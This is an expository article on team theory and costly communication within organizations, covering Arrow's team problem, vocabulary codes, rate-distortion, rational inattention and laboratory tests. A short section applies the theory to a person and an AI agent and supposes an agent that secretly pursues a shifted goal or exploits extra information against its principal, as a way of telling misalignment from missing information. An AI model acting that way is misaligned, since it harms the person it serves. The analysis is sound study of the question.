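# Costly and limited communication between members of an organization who share one goal

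## Teams that share a goal but not their information

Team theory is the branch of economics that studies groups whose members want the same outcome but know different things. For example, a family doctor and a specialist treating the same patient both want the patient well, but only the family doctor has heard the whole history, and a referral letter has room for only some of it. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory from the 1950s onward. Their book *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests" (quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams*, a 2006 review of research on group work). In a dictionary entry, Radner (2018) adds that the members hold common beliefs, and he places the theory midway between the study of one person deciding under uncertainty and game theory.

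A team whose members share a goal can still act badly. Talking takes time and listening takes attention, so each member acts on only part of what the group knows. The models described here leave out conflicts of interest, so any loss in them comes from missing information.

### The team problem

Kenneth Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, sets out the general problem in a few steps. There is a situation, s, which nobody fully knows in advance. Everyone shares a prior, meaning the probabilities they give to the possible situations before any observation or message arrives. Member i then receives some information, yᵢ, and takes an action by following a decision rule, dᵢ, that turns information into action. A single payoff, u, depends on the true situation and on everybody's actions. The team's task is to choose all the rules together, before anyone observes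 anything, so as to make the expected payoff as large as possible:

W = E[ u(s, d₁(y₁), d₂(y₂), …, dₙ(yₙ)) ]

The rule dᵢ can use only yᵢ, however useful the other members' knowledge would be. Arrow calls this restriction informational feasibility and gives it the same standing as the physical limit on how much of a resource exists.

*Language and the Theory of the Firm* (Crémer, Garicano and Prat, 2006) describes a salesman who meets the client and an engineer who has to solve the client's problem. Suppose, for example, that their firm makes four kinds of pump and each client needs exactly one of them: pump A with probability 1/2, pump B with probability 1/4, and pumps C and D with probability 1/8 each. The salesman learns which pump the client needs, and the engineer builds one pump. The team's payoff is 100 if the pump fits and zero if it does not.

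| What the salesman can tell the engineer | What the engineer builds | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A every time | 50 |
| "A" or "not A" | A, or else B | 75 |
| "A or B" or "C or D" | A, or else C | 62.5 |
| The exact pump | The pump the client needs | 100 |

Without a message, the engineer relies on the prior and builds the most common pump. One well-chosen yes-or-no answer recovers half of the resulting loss. The third row shows that the same number of words can recover less if the salesman divides the pumps badly.

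The salesman and the engineer also need to choose their rules together. Suppose the salesman uses his two words to mean "A or B" and "C or D", but the engineer takes them to mean "A" and "not A". She builds A when she hears the first word and B when she hears the second. The expected payoff drops to 50, and the message is worthless even though neither of them lied or was careless.

Good decision rules can also partly replace communication. In Arrow's example, several managers each control one resource. A joint product needs one unit of every resource, and a unit that a manager holds back earns a smaller, fixed return elsewhere. If every manager knew all the supplies, each would contribute an amount equal to the supply of the scarcest resource. But each knows only his own supply. Arrow proves that the best rule is for each manager to contribute his whole supply, up to a common ceiling.

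If two managers have independent supplies, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a unit of the joint product is worth 1 while a unit held back is worth 0.25, Arrow's condition sets the ceiling on each manager's contribution at 0.5. The team then earns about 0.354 on average, compared with 0.333 if both managers always contribute everything and 0.417 if each knows the other's supply. The ceiling therefore recovers a quarter of the loss from not knowing the other's supply, without any communication. The remaining gap, about 0.06, is the most this team should pay for communication.

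The best rules are not always easy to find. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts two results. Radner showed that some set of simple linear rules is optimal when all the uncertain quantities follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and the costs are quadratic. Tsitsiklis and Athans later proved that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in practical time as the problem grows.

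The sender has no reason to lie to the engineer, because a false report could only lead to a pump that pays both of them less. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, accordingly finds no incentive problem in the standard team model. The problem appears once a manager's pay depends on the results of his own unit, because lying to headquarters may then raise his pay. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a sender and a receiver who want different things, and find that the sender deliberately reveals only a range in which the truth lies. Messages cost nothing in that kind of model, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course, notes that it has an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything when the two parties' interests coincide.

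### Bits, mutual information and capacity

The units for measuring messages come from information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three such answers, or three bits.

When the possibilities are not equally likely, the average uncertainty, which Shannon called entropy, is

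H = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

For the pump firm this comes to 1.75 bits, less than the 2 bits for four equally likely pumps, because the engineer already has a fair idea of what the client will want.

Mutual information is the average amount by which a message reduces uncertainty. Before the salesman speaks, the engineer's uncertainty is 1.75 bits. If he says "A", she has no uncertainty left. If he says "not A", three candidates remain, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and her uncertainty is 1.5 bits. The two messages are equally likely, so her remaining uncertainty averages 0.75 bits, and the mutual information is 1 bit.

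A channel is anything that carries information from one member to another, such as a report or a telephone line. Its capacity is the most information it can carry per use. A line that carries one of two words per use, always without error, has a capacity of 1 bit. If noise turns each word into the other 11 percent of the time, the capacity falls to about half a bit.

None of these quantities measures the value of a message to the team. The pair "B" or "not B" carries about 0.81 bits, as does the pair "A or B" or "C or D", but the team earns 75 with the first and 62.5 with the second. The team also earns 75 with the pair "A" or "not A", which carries a full bit, so the additional 0.19 bits do not raise the payoff above that of "B" or "not B". The number of bits limits how much a team can learn, but the payoff depends on whether what it learns improves a decision.

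### Three kinds of limit

Economists have modelled scarce communication in several ways, and the choice of model affects what the best message looks like.

One way to model limited communication is to fix the number of words. Crémer and colleagues assume that the salesman and the engineer can learn a shared vocabulary of at most K words, so some words must cover several needs. An agreed division of needs among words is called a code. Even if each word takes no effort to use and is perfectly clear, the firm loses by lumping different clients together. The pump firm earns 75 with two words, 87.5 with three and 100 with four. Crémer and colleagues contrast their salesman, who cannot convey everything, with the sender in the usual information theory problem, who must convey everything and looks for the most efficient way to do it.

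A fixed capacity, by contrast, lets the team use more of the channel for some messages than for others. Suppose the salesman sends 0 for pump A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. Common requests get short strings and rare ones get long strings, and the average length is 1.75 digits. Over a long run of clients, a channel that carries 1.75 bits per client is therefore enough for the full payoff of 100, even though a rare request takes three digits.

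Dessein, Galeotti and Santos (2016), in *Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, apply a budget of this sort to meetings. Total meeting time across all tasks cannot exceed τ. The chance that a colleague learns what the person in charge of task i has done is 1 − e^(−λtᵢ), where tᵢ is the time given to task i and λ measures how quickly communication succeeds. This budget limits time rather than bits, but they report the same results in a version where messages are noisy and entropy determines the cost of making them more precise.

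The remaining approach puts a price on each message and sets no ceiling. Thomas Marschak (2006), in *Organization Structure*, looks for organizations that perform well given what they spend on observing, sending and using information. He points out that gathering all the information in one place would be wasteful, since much of it would never affect the decision. If the pump firm pays 30 for every message, whatever its length, and nothing for silence, the best plan is for the salesman to say nothing when the client needs pump A and to name the pump otherwise. The engineer reads silence as "A" and always builds the right pump. Because the salesman speaks only half the time, the team nets 85. He stops speaking altogether only if the price rises above 100, and the payoff is then 50 again.

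A vocabulary limit makes the engineer build some wrong pumps. If communication instead has a moderate price, the engineer still builds the right pump every time, but the team has to pay for the communication. According to Arrow, classical team theory uses fixed limits, taking the amount of communication as given and representing the cost of communication by its scarcity. But he also expects more informative signals to be more expensive, in which case a designer has to weigh their price against the better decisions they allow.

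### Where the idea came from

Jacob Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, traced the new work to the economic theory of the firm, statistical decision theory, game theory, and Shannon and Norbert Wiener's theory of communication. The United States Office of Naval Research, particularly its logistics branch, had encouraged this work. Marschak thought the full problem of organization was too big to tackle at once, so he began with a particularly simple form. A draft chapter of the book, *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (Marschak and Radner, 1958), circulated fourteen years before the book appeared.

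Before team theory, economists had long argued for decentralized decisions because moving information is costly. Yet, as Arrow complains, they then looked for schemes that reached the perfect allocation with as few messages as possible. That makes sense only if messages have a cost but it is too small to matter. When the cost is substantial, the best arrangement usually falls short of the perfect allocation, and team theory was built to find out by how much.

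Herbert Simon, a professor of computer science and psychology, argued in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971) that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", a line that Dessein and colleagues quote. On this view, a faster channel may not help an organization whose members already receive more than they can read.

According to Dessein and colleagues, Arrow held in *The Limits of Organization* (1974) that nobody can understand how individuals or organizations behave without considering how little information they can handle. The book also introduced the term "codes" for the specialized languages that organizations use to save on communication, and Crémer and colleagues developed their model from that discussion.

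### The question about AI

Thomas Marschak compares the members of such organizations to "loyal and selfless team members (or well-programmed robots)". The robots were a figure of speech in 2006, but the theory might now apply directly to a team with a person in the salesman's place and an AI system in the engineer's.

The person is the principal, whose goal the pair serves, and the AI is the agent, which acts. The situation includes both what the principal wants and the facts around them, because both determine which action is best. The channel is a prompt, perhaps with a rating afterwards, and people leave a lot out of prompts. We also assume that the agent is perfectly aligned, so it picks the action with the best expected result for the principal, given what it knows. This assumption is strong, but it is useful here because it leaves missing information as the only explanation for a bad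 result.

An AI that wanted exactly what its user wants could still build pump A for a client who needs pump D. In a firm where the salesman can't tell the engineer anything, this happens with one client in eight, even though pump A is the engineer's best choice given what she knows.

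## What is lost when a message is limited

The pump firm's engineer built either the right pump or the wrong one. In many decisions, though, an action can be nearly right, and the loss depends on how far off it is. Suppose the salesman learns the length s of the drive shaft the client needs, and the engineer chooses the length a to cut. The team's loss is the squared error, (a − s)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

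Whatever message m the engineer hears, her expected loss has two parts:

E[(a − s)² | m] = Var(s | m) + (a − E[s | m])²

The team's loss has two parts. The first is the variance of the needed length among all the clients for whom the salesman would send the same message, and the engineer cannot reduce it. The second disappears if she cuts to the average length those clients need. A perfectly aligned engineer therefore does so, and the team's loss equals the variance.

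### A fixed number of words

Let every length between 0 and 1 metre be equally likely. Without a message the engineer cuts half a metre, and the loss is the variance of the whole range, 1/12, or about 0.083. In general, a range of width w has variance w²/12. If the salesman has K words and uses each for an interval of width 1/K, the loss is

D = 1/(12K²)

The loss is 1/48 with a vocabulary of two words, 1/192 with four and 1/768 with eight. Identifying one of K words takes log₂ K bits, so each extra bit doubles the vocabulary, halves the intervals and divides the loss by four.

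Equal intervals are the best choice here. A client falls into an interval of width w with probability w, so the total loss is the sum of w³/12 over the intervals. If the salesman says "short" only below 0.25 metres and "long" for everything else, the loss rises from 0.021 with two equal intervals to 0.036, because widening one interval adds more loss than narrowing the other removes.

Most situations differ in more than one respect. Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009), in *Voronoi Languages*, extend the problem to situations that are points in a space of any number of dimensions, with a loss that grows with the distance between the situation and the receiver's action. In the best code, each word has a prototype, which is the action the receiver takes on hearing it. Under squared error, the prototype is the average of the situations the word covers. The sender picks the word whose prototype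 is closest to the true situation, which divides the space into cells that form a Voronoi tessellation. The cells are convex, so if two situations share a word, every situation on the line between them shares it too.

A code can satisfy both conditions without being the best one. If the sender has two words for a square with sides of length 1, dividing the square into left and right halves gives a loss of 5/48, or about 0.104. Dividing it along the diagonal gives a larger loss of 1/9, or about 0.111, but neither member can reduce that loss by acting alone. Jäger and colleagues show that the diagonal code is unstable, so small changes by both members can lead the team away from it.

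Some inferior codes are stable. For a rectangle with sides of 1 and 0.9, a code that cuts the longer side in half gives a loss of about 0.088, and one that cuts the shorter side in half gives about 0.100. Under the stability condition in Jäger and colleagues, small adjustments will not move a team from the second code to the first, even though both members would gain. A team may therefore keep losing more than its vocabulary requires because of how its code began.

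### A fixed capacity

When the limit is a channel's capacity instead of a list of words, Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest possible loss. The rate R is the number of bits per situation, and the distortion D is the average loss. The rate-distortion function is the least mutual information that any rule linking actions to situations needs in order to keep the loss at or below D:

R(D) = min I(s; a), subject to E[(a − s)²] ≤ D

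For a Gaussian situation with variance σ², the answer takes three steps. A Gaussian quantity with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πe·v), so the receiver's uncertainty starts at ½ log₂(2πe·σ²). If the remaining error has variance D, the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ log₂(2πe·D), because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance. The message must therefore carry at least the difference between the two, ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits, and a signal with suitable Gaussian noise carries exactly that much. Setting this equal to R and solving for D gives

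D = σ²·2^(−2R)

Each extra bit divides the loss by four. One bit leaves 25 percent of the original variance, two bits leave about 6 percent, and three bits leave about 1.6 percent. This original variance, σ², is the uncertainty that remains after the receiver has used any side information, meaning what she knows from other sources. Fano's inequality sets the comparable limit when the receiver must identify one of many separate situations exactly, rather than approximate a number.

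A one-word message loses more than the formula gives. If the salesman can only say "longer than average" or "shorter than average" about a Gaussian length, the best two cuts, one for each answer, leave 1 − 2/π of the variance, or about 36 percent, even though his word carries a full bit. To get close to the formula's 25 percent, he would have to wait until he had many clients and encode all their lengths in one long message. A team that needs an answer for one client now can't do that, so the formula is a lower limit on its loss.

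### A price for information

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, brought Shannon's measure of information into economics by modeling people whose actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of finite capacity. The resulting theory, rational inattention, covers people who choose what to learn or notice under either a limit on information, as in Sims's model, or a penalty for using it. Many later models subtract a penalty, λ, from the payoff for each unit of mutual information, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) do in their review of the field, *Rational Inattention*.

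The usual unit in this literature is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits. If the situation is Gaussian with variance 1, a message that leaves variance D carries ½ ln(1/D) nats. The team then chooses D to minimize

D + λ·½ ln(1/D)

The derivative is 1 − λ/(2D), which is zero when D = λ/2. If λ is 2 or more, this remaining variance would be at least 1, which is no improvement on the prior, so the team does best to send nothing.

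| Price per nat (λ) | Remaining variance | Information bought | Spending on information | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 3.32 bits | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.66 bits | 0.230 | 0.330 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 0.347 | 0.847 |
| 2 or more | 1 | 0 bits | 0 | 1 |

In Sims's theory, the same person makes the effort to get information and acts on it. A team's members share one payoff, so the same calculation applies if the sender spends effort on writing and the receiver on reading, and only their total effort matters.

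A team that pays 0.2 per nat and a team whose channel carries 1.66 bits send equally precise messages, but they respond differently when circumstances change. If errors become ten times as costly, the paying team buys 3.32 bits and lowers its remaining variance to 0.01, while the other team is already using its full capacity. If clients' needs vary more, raising the prior variance from 1 to 4, the paying team buys one more bit and keeps its remaining variance at 0.1, while the loss of the team with the fixed channel rises fourfold.

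The Gaussian case is convenient but depends on the squared-error loss. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, warns that researchers often assumed Gaussian uncertainty in problems where it is not the best choice. In other problems, the best plan can use only a few of the available options. According to Maćkowiak and colleagues, a seller free to set any price may do best to alternate between two, such as a regular price and a sale price.

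### Which distinctions are worth sending

A full description of the situation usually contains far more than the receiver needs. For example, a wedding planner might check twenty yes-or-no facts at the venue, such as whether the lawn is dry and whether the generator has arrived. If all 1,048,576 combinations are equally likely, an exact report takes 20 bits. But the caterer only has to choose between setting the tables on the lawn and setting them in the hall, so the planner can send the single word "lawn" or "hall" and the team loses nothing. That word carries 1 bit if the lawn is the better choice in half of the combinations, and about 0.47 bits on average if it is better in only one in ten.

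In any decision, if two messages lead the receiver to the same action, the sender can merge them without changing the payoff. Merging also never raises the cost of communication, as long as sending less information never costs more. Maćkowiak and colleagues use this step to match each signal with exactly one action. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) shows similarly, in a richer model, that an optimal policy never incurs a cost to encode information that affects neither the choice nor its payoff.

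The planner's one word is enough only because she knows the caterer's options. If he could also rent heaters, he would need to know whether the lawn was cold or flooded. "Hall" doesn't distinguish the two, so the planner would need a third word. A sender who doesn't know what the receiver can do may leave out a distinction the receiver needs.

When information has a price, the team also tolerates some mistakes, mostly those that cost little. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the case of an employer who must accept or reject a job applicant of unknown value x, where rejection is worth R. If the prior is symmetric around R, the best plan is to hire with probability

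P(hire | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − R)/λ))

At a price of 0.5, the employer hires an applicant worth 0.5 more than R about 73 percent of the time, and one worth 2 more than R about 98 percent of the time. The employer never tries to find out exactly how good the applicant is, because only the comparison with R affects the decision.

### Telling ignorance from a different goal

A principal who sees a bad result can use two properties of losses from missing information to help judge whether the agent lacked information or wanted something else.

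Under squared-error loss, a perfectly aligned agent's best action is the expected state given the message, a = E[s | m], so the agent's average error given the message, E[a − s | m], is zero. When the engineer hears "short" for lengths below half a metre, she cuts 0.25 metres, which is too long for some clients and too short for others, but these errors average to zero.

Now suppose the engineer secretly prefers every shaft to be 0.1 metres longer than the client needs. She cuts 0.35 metres instead, and her error averages 0.1. The team's loss is then the remaining variance plus 0.01, the square of that average error. With two words the loss is 0.031, compared with 0.021 for the aligned engineer. With eight words it is 0.0113, compared with 0.0013. Better messages remove almost all of the aligned engineer's loss, but they don't reduce the 0.01 that comes from the different goal. *Quadratic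 Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria* (2015) represents a conflict of interest with the same kind of fixed shift, but in the sender's goal. Such a conflict also changes the messages, and Förster and Riedel, in *Distorted Voronoi languages*, study its effect on the codes that Jäger and colleagues describe.

The errors cancel across all the clients who produce the same message, but they need not cancel for any one client. Someone who needs 0.45 metres will get 0.25 after every "short", an error of the same size and direction each time. In the Gaussian example with a price of 0.2, the agent's action moves on average only 0.9 units for each unit the situation differs from the prior average. A person with unusual wants will therefore keep getting results that are too ordinary, even from an agent that shares those wants completely.

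An aligned agent's errors can also fail to average zero if the loss has a different shape. If each centimetre too short is three times as bad for the client as each centimetre too long, the engineer who hears "short" should cut the shaft to 0.375 metres. Her shafts will then be too long on average, as the client would want. A prior that doesn't match the actual clients has a similar effect. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that a wrong prior can also direct attention to the wrong things.

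The second property is that better information never lowers the team's best attainable expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of the message. Someone who receives a more detailed message can ignore the extra detail and act as before, so the best rule under the detailed message does at least as well as the best rule under the coarse one. This assumes that the team can choose its rules again when the message changes. Because the property concerns expected payoffs, a better-informed team may still do worse in a particular case.

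An agent whose goal differs from the principal's may use better information against the principal. Suppose a seller on commission can offer a customer an ordinary product or one of two overpriced ones. The ordinary product earns the seller 60 and is worth 60 to the customer. The customer will fall for exactly one of the overpriced products, and each is equally likely to be the one. Offering that product earns the seller 100 and gives the customer only 20, while offering the other ends the sale and leaves both with nothing. A seller who doesn't know which one will work expects 50 from guessing, and so offers the ordinary product. A seller who does know offers the overpriced product that will work, and the customer's payoff falls from 60 to 20. A seller who shared the customer's goal would offer the ordinary product in both cases.

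If giving an agent more information makes the principal's expected results worse, even after the agent has had a chance to adjust, the cause can't be missing information. The agent may have a different goal, or it may share the principal's goal but handle the information badly.

### Experiments on the cost of information

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) separated the use of information from its cost in four laboratory experiments. Students saw a screen with 100 red and blue balls and chose among options whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls. They knew the prior probabilities and could look for as long as they liked for free, so any mistakes came from their unwillingness to spend more time and effort. Each student repeated each problem 50 to 75 times, so the researchers could estimate how often that student chose each option in each situation.

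The first experiment, with 28 students, tested whether people adjust their attention. A safe option paid 50 points, and a second option paid slightly more if there were 51 red balls on the screen and less if there were 49. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. When there were 51 red balls, students now chose the second option 56 percent of the time, up from 28 percent. The third option had made it worthwhile to look carefully, and students who did so discovered when the second option was best. If people received a fixed amount of noisy information, adding an option could not make an existing one more popular.

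In the second experiment, 52 students judged whether 49 or 51 balls were red. A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and each point gave a 1 percent chance of winning $40. Accuracy rose from 67 percent at the lowest reward to 75 percent at the highest. That increase is evidence against a strict capacity limit, under which people could not gather more information when the reward rose.

The increase was also much smaller than a constant price per nat would produce. With two equally likely situations and a reward r for the right answer, that model gives

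ln(p / (1 − p)) = r/λ

where p is the probability of being right. An accuracy of 67 percent at 5 points implies a price of about 7 points per nat, and at 95 points the accuracy should then exceed 99.99 percent. Averaging over students with different costs would make the group respond more slowly than the model implies, so Dean and Neligh also compared each student's accuracy at different rewards. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly slower response than the model allows and only 8 a significantly faster one.

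The students still made sensible use of what they had noticed. Dean and Neligh checked whether any student could have gained by systematically switching from one answer to the other, given the information that the student's choices revealed. They also checked whether each student's attention was consistent with some cost of information, of any form. 81 percent of students did not significantly violate either condition, and only 2 percent failed the first. Most of the wrong answers are therefore consistent with students having limited information and using it well.

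The third experiment varied the prior for 54 students and gave mixed results. If each nat of information takes the same effort to acquire, people should stop looking once the prior is more extreme than the beliefs they would otherwise have reached. Roughly 30 percent of the students who should have stopped did so, while 13 percent or fewer of those who should have kept looking stopped.

In the fourth experiment, 23 students only had to judge whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold near 50. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball of distance from the threshold. Under a mutual-information cost, distance should make no difference, because all counts on the same side of the threshold call for the same action. The group was small and came from a single session, but the effect appeared in all four versions of the task.

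Dean and Neligh (2023) kept their main conclusion in the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*. Caplin and Dean had earlier found the same weak response to rewards. In *Rationally Inattentive Consumer*, Civelli, Deck and colleagues (2018) report an experiment on spending out of an uncertain income, in which behaviour was largely in line with rational inattention. This result supports the general idea that attention is costly more than it supports any exact formula for the cost.

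Several other cost functions fit the ball experiments better. One raises mutual information to a power, so that each additional nat can cost more than the last. Another replaces Shannon's entropy with generalized entropy, a family of measures with one adjustable parameter. A third, by the economists Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford, groups similar situations into neighbourhoods and adds a cost for telling apart situations in the same neighbourhood. Dean and Neligh compared the functions using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that is lower, and therefore better, when a function fits closely and has few parameters.

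| Cost function | Second experiment (rewards) | Fourth experiment (similarity) | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 379 | 485 | 1,689 |
| With neighbourhoods | 379 | 326 | 1,690 |
| With neighbourhoods and a power | 55 | 334 | 670 |
| With neighbourhoods and generalized entropy | 56 | 334 | 647 |

These functions describe both tasks well, but the best parameter values differ between them. The power is 4.23 in the second experiment and 0.94 in the fourth, so the functions do not yet give a cost that can be applied to a new task.

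Theorists have since looked for broader classes of costs that remain easy to use. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) introduces one called "f-information", which includes mutual information and most of the alternatives. In *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, Ui (2026) studies a part of that class with a single parameter, α, which equals −1 for mutual information. From Dean and Neligh's individual data, Ui estimates an α of around 3. By Ui's formulas, a person with that value who is right 67 percent of the time for 5 points would be right about 91 percent of the time for 95 points. This is closer to the students' average of 75 percent, but still well above it. Applied work often still assumes that costs are proportional to mutual information, as *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) does.

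Maćkowiak and colleagues defend mutual information as a benchmark for cases where people can get information in whatever form suits them. Counting balls is not such a case, but they point out that mutual information would fit better if the students could ask a knowledgeable person which colour was more common, since the answer would be as easy to obtain for 51 balls as for 90. Sending a message within a team is often more like asking that question than counting the balls. A salesman who already knows the length of the shaft can say "long" as easily for 0.51 metres as for 0.9. If he has to judge the length by eye, the 0.51-metre shaft will take more effort, and mutual information alone does not reflect that difference.

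## How an organization chooses its vocabulary

A firm whose staff can learn only a few technical words has to decide what each word will cover. In the pump firm, a vague word sometimes led the engineer to build the wrong pump. Crémer and colleagues assume instead that when the salesman's word covers several possible problems, the engineer examines the client's case until she knows which one it is. The cost of this work, called the diagnosis cost, rises with the number of problems the word covers.

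The firm's code still has at most K words. Word k covers nₖ problems, which is its breadth. The salesman uses it with probability pₖ, the combined probability of the problems it covers. If diagnosis costs d(n) after a word of breadth n, the expected diagnosis cost per client is

D = Σ pₖ·d(nₖ)

The best code has the lowest D.

Suppose a firm's unit A faces four problems with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and its staff can learn two words. Diagnosing a problem costs d(n) = n, where n is the number of candidate problems. Without a code, every diagnosis costs 4.

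| One word covers | The other covers | Expected diagnosis cost |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | Problems 2, 3 and 4 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Problems 1 and 2 | Problems 3 and 4 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.0 |
| Problem 4 | Problems 1, 2 and 3 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.8 |

### Precise words for frequent problems

The best code in the table gives the most common problem its own word and uses a vague word for the rest. Crémer and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. If a broad word covers a frequent problem and a narrow word covers a rarer one, swapping the two problems lowers the cost, because both words keep their breadth but the salesman uses the narrow word more often. The saving is the difference between the two words' diagnosis costs multiplied by the difference between the two problems' probabilities. In the last row of the table, swapping problems 1 and 4 saves (3 − 1) ×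 (0.6 − 0.1) = 1, which lowers the cost from 2.8 to 1.8.

If each extra candidate adds at least as much to the diagnosis cost as the one before, people never use a word more often than one that covers at least two fewer problems. This may not hold when the difference is only one problem. For example, with three almost equally likely problems and two words, one word has to cover two problems, and the salesman will use it about two-thirds of the time.

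Swapping isn't always possible, because some situations have a natural order that words must follow. In Crémer and colleagues' example of the colour spectrum, each word must cover a continuous range of shades. They show that a similar pattern holds for neighbouring words, where the broader word covers shades that come up less often on average, and people use it less.

For example, suppose the shades are numbered from 0 to 1 and how often people need to mention a shade is proportional to its number. If the diagnosis cost equals the width of the stretch a word covers, the best boundary between two words is at about 0.61. The first word then covers 61 percent of the spectrum but accounts for only 37 percent of uses. This division has an expected diagnosis cost of 0.472, compared with 0.5 for two words of equal width. Equal intervals were best for the drive shafts because every length was equally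 likely.

### The value of an extra word

A code works best when the environment is predictable. If one of three problems has probability p above one-third and the other two are equally likely, the best two-word code has one word for the most likely problem and one for the other two. The expected cost is then p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p, which falls as p rises.

| Words available | Predictable business (p = 0.8) | Unpredictable business (p = 0.4) |
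|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

The second word saves 1.8 in the predictable business and 1.4 in the unpredictable one. The third saves 0.2 in the predictable business and 0.6 in the unpredictable one. Crémer and colleagues find more generally that moving from one word to a limited code helps most where a few problems dominate, and moving from a limited code to a complete one helps most where they don't.

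When words have a price, how much vocabulary a firm should learn depends on how predictable its problems are. At 1.5 per extra word, the predictable business learns two words and the unpredictable one doesn't adopt a code. At 0.5, the predictable business still learns two, but the unpredictable one learns all three. A firm with no technical vocabulary may therefore face more varied problems than a firm with a simple one, and it might adopt a very detailed vocabulary if the price fell far enough.

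### Why dialects lose

Suppose the firm also has a unit B, whose clients bring the same four problems with the probabilities reversed to 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Its best two-word code gives problem 4 its own word and also costs 1.8. If one engineer takes messages from both salesmen, it seems natural for her to learn a separate code for each.

In the model, it is never best for the engineer to learn a separate dialect for each salesman. If everyone can learn four words, two dialects of two words each use up her vocabulary and leave the cost at 1.8. If she and both salesmen shared the same four words instead, they could name every problem exactly, at a cost of 1.

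In the general proof, one salesman borrows the other's words. Crémer and colleagues illustrate this with six problems. Salesman A uses the words {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}, while salesman B uses {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, so the engineer has to know five words. If salesman B adopts {1, 4}, his old words shrink to {2, 3} and {5, 6}. Each of his words now covers two problems instead of three, and the engineer still needs only five words. Such borrowing can improve the codes as long as they differ, so it stops only when the salesmen share one code. The best shared code is the one that would suit a single salesman who faced both groups of clients.

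Crémer and colleagues call the result "too strong", since it depends on everyone having the same limit on how many words they can learn. If the salesmen can learn two words but the engineer can learn four, the two dialects cost 1.8, less than the 2.0 of the best shared code. Crémer and colleagues expect real engineers and managers to know more words than the salesmen do, either because people can learn extra words at a cost instead of facing a fixed limit, or because firms choose people with large vocabularies for those jobs. The salesmen would then share some words and keep others for problems that one of them meets much more often.

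The weaker claim is that each additional dialect uses up vocabulary that could have made a shared code more precise. The model leaves out conversations among the salesmen, which would strengthen the case for a shared code.

### Separate codes, a common code or a translator

Most firms have more than one engineer. If units A and B each have their own engineer, they can keep separate codes and never speak to each other. The units may still want to cooperate, because one engineer may be idle while the other has too many clients.

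Crémer and colleagues illustrate the gain from cooperation with a firm of two units, each with one salesman and one engineer. Each engineer can serve one client per period. Each salesman gets no client with probability p, two with the same probability, and otherwise one. If p is 0.32 and the units work separately, they serve an average of 1.36 clients per period in total. In about 20 percent of periods, one salesman has two clients and the other has none. If the units cooperate, they can send the extra client to the idle engineer, which raises the average to 1.56, an increase of 15 percent. About 13 percent of the clients served then see the other unit's engineer.

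To send a client to the other unit, a salesman must be able to describe the client's problem to that unit's engineer. Crémer and colleagues compare three arrangements. The units can stay separate, adopt a common code, or keep different codes and employ a translator. The translator hears the problem in one unit's code, works out exactly what it is, and describes it in the other unit's code.

Let q₀ be the number of clients the units serve without cooperation and q₁ the number with it. Each client brings in revenue of 1, and c is the money cost of one unit of diagnosis. The profits are

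Separate codes: q₀·(1 − c·D_S)

Common code: q₁·(1 − c·D_C)

Translator: q₁·(1 − c·D_T) − t

Here D_S, D_C and D_T are the average diagnosis costs under the best codes for each arrangement, and t is the cost of employing the translator.

Separate codes have the lowest diagnosis cost because each fits its own unit's clients. A common code can't do better, since either unit could have chosen it as its separate code. With equal numbers of clients, the pooled probabilities are 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35, and the best common code with two words has a diagnosis cost of 2.0. With a translator, each engineer hears mostly about her own unit's clients and sometimes about the other's. If 87 percent of the clients she hears about are her own unit's, her best code has a diagnosis cost of 1.93.

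Taking q₀ as 1 and q₁ as 1.15, a common code beats separate codes when

1.15·(1 − 2c) > 1 − 1.8c

which simplifies to c < 0.3. Below that level, the extra clients are worth more than the extra diagnosis. The model restricts c to between 0.25 and 0.5 in this example. If c were lower, an engineer could make money from clients who had never spoken to a salesman, and if it were higher, the firm could lose money when all problems were equally likely.

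If the translator costs 0.022 for each client the separate units could serve, the translator is the best choice when c is between about 0.27 and 0.31.

| Cost of diagnosis (c) | Separate codes | Common code | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.532 | **0.552** | 0.551 |
| 0.29 | 0.478 | 0.483 | **0.484** |
| 0.35 | **0.370** | 0.345 | 0.351 |

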